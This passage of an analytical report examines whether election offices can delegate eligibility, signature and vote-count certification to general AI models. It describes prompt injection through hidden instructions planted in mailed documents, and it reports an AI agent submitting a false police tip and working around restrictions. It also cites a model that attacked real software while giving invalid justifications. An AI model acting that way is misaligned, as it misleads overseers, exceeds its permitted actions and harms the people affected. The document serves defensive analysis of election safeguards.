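North Carolina's State Board set one match sensitivity for all ten counties in its trial. With a general model, a county clerk could unknowingly loosen or tighten the standard by rephrasing a sentence in the prompt. Offices can prevent this by agreeing on and publishing one wording, but they would have to test every later edit as carefully as a new threshold.

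Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If 1 in 25 ballot readings changed between counts, two counts of 100,000 ballots would disagree on about 4,000 of them. Offices can usually reduce this randomness, but doing so does not correct ballots the model misreads every time.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A ballot scanner ignores what a voter writes in the margin. A general model receives the office's instructions and the voter's document as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably keep the two apart. If a letter contains "The clerk has already verified this document", the model may accept it as a fact or follow it as an order. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text planted on a web page could redirect a chatbot that read the page. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei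 found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white type, for AI reviewers to be positive.

Election offices receive many documents, such as registration forms, proofs of address and challenges to other voters, from people who want a particular decision. An attacker could mail in a document containing a sentence written to manipulate the model, without access to the office's computers. A sentence that works in one county would probably also work in every other county that uses the same model.

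An office can limit the damage from a hidden instruction by allowing the model only a few fixed answers and denying it the power to change records. The instruction could not then delete the register, but it could still make the model answer "match" for a forger, because "match" must be one of the allowed answers.

False entries can also come from AI agents that nobody told to lie. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Offices that accept registrations, objections or challenges online therefore need to verify who sent each form before acting on it.

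The model's instructions forbade it to log in or create accounts but, according to Anthropic, "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it.

Anthropic called most of the actions it disclosed forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This would be a problem in a certifier, which must sometimes refuse to certify. An agent told to produce a national total by midnight might substitute estimates for missing polling-station forms, such as those Kenya's commission lacked in 2017.

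### Updates between elections

Companies that sell access to AI models often replace old versions, so an office that tested a model in spring could be using a different certifier by November without changing anything itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Today's models handle that task easily, but their makers still change them after release. Changing a setting can matter too, since longer reasoning changed which model did best on the eye charts.

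An office can avoid unannounced changes by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. It can store a copy, record a digital fingerprint of the files, and check before each election that the fingerprint has not changed. The most capable models are mostly not open-weight. A frozen copy also keeps every weakness discovered after the office approves it, including any vulnerability to a hidden sentence that makes it output "match".

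### Explanations that may not give the real reason

Voters removed from the electoral roll in West Bengal complained that judicial officers had given no reasons. A general AI model could write a fluent explanation for each of several million decisions, but the explanation might not describe what led to the decision.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that had tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In reconstructions of the test, the model frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

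Suppose a model flags a voter because her surname has an unusual spelling, but gives an outdated proof of address as the reason. She brings a newer document and wins her appeal, but the next check flags her again. Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, but a tribunal can question them and compare their answers with their other decisions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people oversee advanced models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

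Some explanations are useful even if they don't reveal how the model reached its decision. For example, anyone with both documents can check the claim that "the birth certificate shows 1984 and the roll shows 1948."

### When two checkers make the same mistake

The Election Assistance Commission suggests using several AI tools and comparing their outputs to reduce bias. This helps less if the tools make the same mistakes.

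Suppose that two checkers each miss 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error only 0.01% of the time, which is 1% of 1%. But some misses may have a common cause, such as a smudged scan that defeats any reader or a gap in the data that both companies used for training. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants use a simple formula for this. If each checker misses a share *p* of errors, and a fraction β of those misses are shared, then:

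share of errors that both miss = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. So even if the two checkers share only a tenth of their misses, the pair misses nearly eleven times as many errors as two independent checkers would. A third checker that shares the same common cause adds almost nothing.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed per 100,000 if independent | Errors missed per 100,000 if a tenth of misses are shared |
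|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 |

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Offices would naturally choose accurate models, which are more likely to share errors.

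Kim and colleagues also simulated how this affects people who apply to one decision-maker after another. They had models screen CVs for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had picked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been poorly suited to the job. But a voter whom one model wrongly rejects could similarly be rejected by a different model on appeal.

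Pairing models from different families may do little to keep both from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates varied so much that they mattered more than the choice of family.

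The formula replaces β with the measured correlation between two checkers' errors. The correlation for the models' written answers was about 0.25. If two ballot checkers each missed 1% of errors and had the same correlation, both would miss about 0.26% of errors, 26 times the figure for independent checkers. Nobody has measured the correlation for ballot checking, which is a different task from judging true-or-false claims.

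Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without knowing the correct answers. An office could ask a model whether two signatures come from the same person, and separately whether they come from different people. If both answers are yes, one must be wrong. The number of signature pairs on which two models both give contradictory answers is a minimum for the errors they share. The check misses cases where both models are consistently wrong.

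On the eye charts, a score based only on how much the four models agreed with one another tracked their accuracy almost perfectly. An office could use such a score to spot a weak model, but not to settle an individual ballot.

### The case for using AI

Some of the best uses of AI in elections do not require anyone to trust a model's judgment. Software that adds vote totals has an exact specification, so a mathematician can prove that it is correct and a small checking program can verify every step of the proof. The best-known proof of this kind, for the core of an operating system called seL4, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI models can now do much of that work, and the checking program would reject the proof if the model made a mistake. A proof would not have prevented the errors in Antrim or Northampton, where staff gave sound software the wrong ballot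 information. But a model could compare every ballot layout with the official candidate list before an election, and a person could confirm each mismatch in seconds.

AI can also help officials find security flaws before attackers do. Researchers found the flaws in the Swiss system in 2019 by reading its code. A model could read every new release of every voting system, including those too obscure to interest volunteers. Attackers can use the same models, so election offices have a strong reason to search first and leave enough time to install repairs.

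In West Bengal, wrongly restoring a voter is easier to correct than a wrong removal that lasts through an election. Suppose a model found good documents in 60% of the roughly 2.2 million appeals from removed voters, and judges approved those cases after checking a random sample. At their late-summer pace, the tribunals could hear the rest in a little over two years instead of 5.6. Judges could also use the sample to estimate how often the model was wrong. The model would not need to reject anyone, because every case it could not confirm would go to a judge.

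The strongest case for using a general AI model is in counting votes. Officials usually audit a sample of ballots because people read slowly. A model could read an image of every ballot, so the check would cover a fault confined to a few precincts, which a sample can miss. Maryland has used a separate company's software to recount its ballot images since 2016. Images are weaker evidence than paper because the scanner may be faulty or hacked. *UnclearBallot* (Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) showed that malicious software could automatically move the marks on ballot images.

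A risk-limiting audit of the paper compensates for that weakness, so the system would stay software-independent even if a general model misread ballots, followed a hidden instruction or behaved differently on election day. The audit checks only the count, not identity, presence or eligibility.

### AI systems that need to know who holds office

AI systems may also have to rely on certificates. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power unlawfully have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would escape that check. Among other things, they propose that developers and governments make sure AI systems refuse to help with a coup. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that AI agents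 should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to.

An agent can follow such a rule only if it can tell who lawfully holds office, which can be hard when the official result conflicts with the evidence. After Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results for each polling station. The opposition published printed tally sheets it had collected from more than 80% of the voting machines, and they showed Edmundo González far ahead.

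An agent built to accept whatever the official certifier declares would have served Maduro. Requiring a digital signature on the certificate would not have prevented this, because the signature would have been genuine. This design is predictable and hard to fool with a forged document, but whoever controls the certifier also controls every agent that obeys it.

An agent that weighed the evidence itself might have sided with González. But it would be acting as a scorer nobody had appointed, and anyone with convincing fake tally sheets could turn it against a lawful government. If one transfer of power in 1,000 is unlawful, an agent that detects 95% of the unlawful ones and wrongly doubts 1% of the rest would doubt about ten lawful governments for every unlawful one it caught. An agent that refuses lawful orders from an elected president could help bring about a coup.

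Developers could avoid part of the problem by having agents refuse certain acts, such as destroying ballots or altering a certified count, no matter who gives the order. An agent would not need to know who is president to refuse these. The rule would cover far fewer cases than a general duty to refuse unlawful orders. A president may lawfully order an arrest, for example, and whether a particular arrest is lawful may depend on a court whose own membership is in dispute.

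The same error can also affect both roles. If one company's model reads the tally sheets and another copy of it decides whose orders the army's software should follow, the second copy will probably accept a forged sheet that the first accepted.

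## Conditions for delegating certification to AI

Election offices that want to rely on software already face several sets of rules. Most of the people who wrote them were thinking of voting machines, not a general AI model that could check the voter roll, compare signatures and read the ballots.

### What existing standards demand

*Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021) contains the US Election Assistance Commission's (EAC) voluntary guidelines for equipment that records and counts votes. They require software independence, which manufacturers typically achieve with paper records that people can audit (EAC, 2025). The guidelines would therefore not exclude a general AI model that read paper ballots. Verified Voting, which campaigns for auditable elections, told the EAC that a system without evidence that people can audit is "unacceptably dangerous", however reliable it is otherwise.

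The EAC's certification programme would suit a general model less well. It uses a procedure called a trusted build to show that the program on a machine matches the source code that testers examined. A model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. A trusted build could show which weights a machine holds, but testers would learn little from examining them about how the machine will read a smudged oval on a ballot.

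The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, recommended its own standards in 2017. *Updated European Standards for E-voting* (2017) counts 49 of them and notes that they now also cover the electronic counting of paper ballots. The Council wants systems to be "open to independent verification". Unlike the US requirement, its standards also ask for independent evidence that the result includes only eligible voters' votes, and the reliability of that evidence depends on the accuracy of the electoral register.

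The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, addressed AI in its *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024). It calls for clear rules on who is accountable for an AI system's decisions, and for independent audits with public findings. It also says that voters should be able to challenge both an election office's choice of tool and any decision based on the tool's recommendation. It adds that offices should not remove anyone from the register by automated processing alone, unless the person consents or a law with suitable safeguards allows it.

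That exception is wide, since a parliament can pass a law and call its safeguards suitable. It is also easy to involve a human just enough that a decision is not made by a machine "alone". The officers in West Bengal who signed thousands of notices a day had less than half a minute for each case.

### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the other three texts. It imposes duties, including accuracy, risk management and human oversight, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a human reviewer.

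The list includes AI intended to influence an election. The Commission takes this to mean systems such as campaign chatbots and apps that recommend a party, not systems that establish who may vote or who won. The draft explicitly excludes ballot counting from the category. The other answers below follow from its general rules.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and adding up ballots | No | It is a technical aid, not meant to influence voters |
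| Checking a claimed identity by fingerprint, face or signature | No | The Act exempts one-to-one verification |
| Searching fingerprints for people who registered twice | Probably not | Applicants actively take part when they give their prints |
| Matching the voter roll with other databases | No | The annex does not list it |
| Counting a quorum by face recognition from ceiling cameras | Probably | It identifies people without their active involvement |
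| Helping judges decide removed voters' appeals | Yes | The annex lists help with interpreting facts and law |

Oddly, the high-risk duties do not apply to software that flags a voter for removal, though they do apply to software that helps a judge hear that voter's appeal. They also do not cover software that decides who is eligible to vote, even though they cover software that decides who is eligible for essential welfare benefits.

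European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) asks the Commission to state that systems for maintaining or verifying voter lists are out of scope because their purpose is administrative. It accepts that errors "could indirectly affect participation". The exclusion is a fair reading of an Act that classifies systems by purpose, but a voter wrongly removed from a list loses the vote directly. The Commission can add uses to the Act's list by delegated act, and EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

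The Commission expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date of the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original Act set. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. An older high-risk system could therefore still be used in the 2029 European Parliament election without meeting the duties.

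### Eight conditions

The failures in earlier sections suggest a stricter list than any of these texts contains. An office should not let an AI system certify a procedural fact unless it meets all eight conditions:

1. The office keeps an evidence trail that the AI cannot alter. Sarasota's touchscreens held the only record of the votes, so nobody could settle what had happened to 18,000 of them.
2. Testers measure false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the kinds of people the system will judge. North Carolina's signature trial did not measure false acceptances.
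3. Nobody loses a registration or a ballot on a flag alone. Missouri told clerks to bar flagged voters before anyone had verified the flags.
4. Before launch, the office estimates how many appeals to expect and arranges to hear them in time. West Bengal's tribunals had restored only 1,607 voters by the second polling day.
5. The check on the model does not share the model's failures. When two language models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer.
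6. Staff have rehearsed a fallback. Uganda's rules did not cover a verification kit that would not start.
7. The office runs a fixed version of the model that outsiders can identify. In Antrim County, some scanners used an older ballot definition than the central computer.
8. One named official answers for the result. In Denton County, it was hard to say who had decided that 58 flagged voters were ineligible.

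The US and European voting standards cover the evidence trail well. The Venice Commission covers accountability and, with exceptions, removal. None of the four texts requires an office to show that it can hear the appeals its software will cause.

The third condition is easy to meet on paper. *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (Juneja, 2024) recommends that offices use matching software only within a human-led process, as a starting point for investigation. But reviewers who see hundreds of flags a day may start approving them all. An office can test for this by planting flags it knows are wrong, much as airports test security screeners with fake images of weapons. If reviewers approve most of the planted flags, they are leaving the decisions to the software.

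### Showing which model ran

An office may approve one model and run another, by accident or on purpose. Outsiders can detect this in several ways, which differ in whom the outsiders have to trust.

The cheapest method is a signed log. For each envelope, the computer records the model's answer and digital fingerprints of the model's files, the instructions and the scanned image. It signs the entry with a secret key and adds the fingerprint of the previous entry, so anyone who changes entry 500 breaks the link to entry 501. If the office gives every party the latest fingerprint each evening, it cannot later rewrite the log unnoticed. But staff could run a different model and log the approved model's fingerprint, so outsiders still have to trust the office to make truthful entries.

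Hardware attestation moves that trust to a chip. Some processors measure the program they load and sign a statement about it with a key that staff cannot read. Outsiders then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has stolen the key. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow.

A cryptographic proof of computation does not require trust in the office or the chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, like the sealed envelope in the Swiss voting system. With each answer, the operator also publishes a proof that those weights, applied to that input, produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof with much less work than repeating the calculation.

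An old shortcut for checking multiplication shows how this is possible. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a computer multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), and reports an answer with rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). A checker can test this without redoing the multiplication:

1. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3.
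2. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 16.
3. Multiplying the first matrix by 2 and 16 gives 34 and 70.
4. Multiplying the reported answer by 1 and 3 also gives 34 and 70, so the answer passes.

If the computer had reported 21 instead of 20, the last step would have given 73 instead of 70. A wrong answer can pass only if the checker picks unlucky numbers, and the checker can repeat the test with new ones. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while checking the answer takes about three million.

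Cryptographic proofs let people check a model's answer without seeing its weights. Producing such a proof has so far taken far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models. If the model is open-weight, an opposing party can instead run the same files on the same software image and compare answers, although small differences between chips occasionally change a result.

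All these methods establish that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular input, but not that the voter signed the envelope. A proof of the calculation in Antrim would have shown that the approved software correctly processed results from scanners with an outdated ballot file. The program at Beanstalk also did what its published code specified. These methods would still help a court, because either side could reproduce a disputed answer, which the sub-postmasters could not do with Horizon.

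### How large a trial must be

If a model makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen cases, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. A model with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting all *n* cases right. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting 3,000 cases right is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher error rates it is smaller. Testers therefore need about 3,000 cases without a mistake to support an error rate below 0.1%.

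A few mistakes do not rule a model out, but they make the trial longer.

| Mistakes found | Cases needed to support an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

Testers have to choose the number of cases in advance. If they keep adding cases until the model passes, a bad model gets many chances to pass by luck.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. In a random sample of 3,000 voters, a group that makes up 2% of the electorate supplies about 60 cases. If the model makes no errors on those 60, testers can conclude only that the group's error rate is below 5%. To support a rate of 0.1%, they need another 3,000 cases from that group.

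Ten groups would need 30,000 cases in total, and the risk that a group passes by luck becomes a problem again. If the true error rate were just above 0.1% in all ten groups, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. Requiring 5,300 clean cases from each group brings that chance back to about 5%.

The test cases must have answers known from a source other than the model. To measure false rejections, an office can collect new signatures from voters who sign in front of staff. Measuring false acceptances requires forgeries. If the model catches all 60 test forgeries, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar forgeries.

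The bound applies only to envelopes like those in the trial, which is an important limit. Volunteers who spend an afternoon copying signatures are probably worse at it than a criminal who has practised against the same model. The election could also include a thousand envelopes carrying a hidden instruction that the trial never tested. A larger trial does not extend the bound to new kinds of attack.

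### A city with 100,000 mail ballots

In this example, which uses invented figures, a city receives 100,000 mail ballots in an election for mayor and wants to use one general AI model at every step. Five clerks can each spend six hours a day on doubtful cases during the ten working days between the arrival of the ballots and the count, for a total of 300 hours.

| Step | Model's output | Errors against voters | Errors in the other direction |
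|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 590 voters flagged | 500 eligible voters flagged | 10 of 100 ineligible voters missed |
| Identity | 1,040 signatures rejected | 1,000 genuine signatures rejected | 10 of 50 forgeries accepted |
| Count | 51,000 votes to 49,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The model fails at certifying eligibility. If the city cancelled the registration of everyone it flagged, 500 eligible voters would lose their vote to stop 90 ineligible ones. Clerks can still investigate its flags, provided that the city keeps a dated copy of the register and the clerks, not the voters, have to find the evidence. Investigating all 590 flags at 20 minutes each would take about 197 hours.

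Telephoning voters to check the rejected signatures takes 15 minutes each, or 260 hours in total. Each job fits within the 300 hours, but together they take 457. An office that planned for each system separately would discover the shortfall only after the ballots arrived. The city can avoid it by checking eligibility before it mails the ballots.

The signature errors also vary by age. In a trial with 3,000 genuine signatures from each age group, the model wrongly rejected 18 from voters under 70 (0.6%) and 78 from older voters (2.6%). At these rates, older voters account for 520 of the 1,000 wrong rejections, though they returned only a fifth of the ballots. The model is therefore unfit to reject ballots on its own, and clerks have to decide every rejection.

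The model's acceptances are easier to defend. Before anyone opens the envelopes, clerks telephone 300 randomly chosen voters whose signatures the model accepted and ask whether they returned a ballot. At five minutes a call, this adds 25 hours, for a total of 285. The voters' answers do not depend on handwriting, so the check does not share the model's weakness. If all 300 confirm, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted ballots, or about 990, are forged. A forged ballot that switches a vote from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two, so 990 could move it by at most 1,980 votes, just short of the winner's lead of 2,000. The clerks would have to treat voters they could not reach as possible forgeries, which would raise the 1% limit and could leave the outcome in doubt.

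The city has no good fallback for this step. If the model became unavailable, clerks would have to compare 100,000 signatures themselves. At 30 seconds each, this would take 833 hours, so the city would need 14 clerks for the full ten days, not counting time spent on doubtful cases. The identity check does not pass until the city has arranged for these clerks.

Vote counting meets the conditions for delegation. The model records its reading of every ballot, and staff can match each record to the paper. If the records are right, a comparison audit with a 5% risk limit needs a sample of about 310 ballots for a two-point lead. The city does not have to know the model's error rate, because the audit limits the risk of certifying a wrong outcome, whatever caused the error.

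A closer race would change these answers. With a lead of 200 votes, the audit would need about 3,100 ballots, which is still manageable. The clerks would also need to make about 3,000 telephone calls to rule out a number of forgeries large enough to change the result. They could make the extra calls after the count, but by then they could no longer remove a forged vote.

### Four positions on delegation

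Some people would not let AI decide any fact that a vote's validity depends on. They argue that a certificate binds people who had no part in making it, so its author should be someone a court can question and the public can dismiss. One model used everywhere could also repeat the same mistake in every county, a worry the German Constitutional Court had about voting computers. This position is strongest for decisions to refuse someone a vote and for disputes about what a rule means, such as whether a proxy counts as presence. It is weaker as a general rule, because officials already sign totals that software produced, and an official with two minutes per case is not much of a safeguard.

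A more permissive view allows AI only as a second checker. A person decides without seeing the model's answer, and the model then looks for mistakes. A model error wastes a few minutes of staff time, unless staff defer to it. In Waukesha County, a program that compared the clerk's figures with the cities' published totals would have found Brookfield's missing votes on election night. The approach suits quorum and recorded votes, because a clerk can resolve a mismatch between the list of names and a video of the chamber while the members are still there. But it saves no labour, and if most alarms are false, staff will stop reading them.

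The main reason to have AI certify first and people audit its work is volume. People cannot read every ballot or compare every signature both quickly and carefully, but they can examine a random sample and say how large an error it could have missed. The arrangement suits counting paper ballots, accepting signatures and clearing voters whom another system wrongly flagged, as long as people decide every rejection. One objection is that an office will be tempted to shrink an audit that has found no errors for ten years, but writing the risk limit into law makes that harder. UNDP also wants political and social consensus before offices adopt AI that affects rights or is highly autonomous, and a losing candidate is more likely to accept an audit that all parties agreed on beforehand.

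Full delegation is reasonable where the result comes with a proof that anyone can check. If a program adds up published precinct totals, or tallies encrypted votes and proves the sum, a false total would fail the check whether a careful official or a hostile AI produced it. A human signature would not make the total more reliable. No such proof covers eligibility, identity or presence, so this argument does not extend to them. Human trustees should keep the decryption key, because a correct total does not keep individual votes secret.
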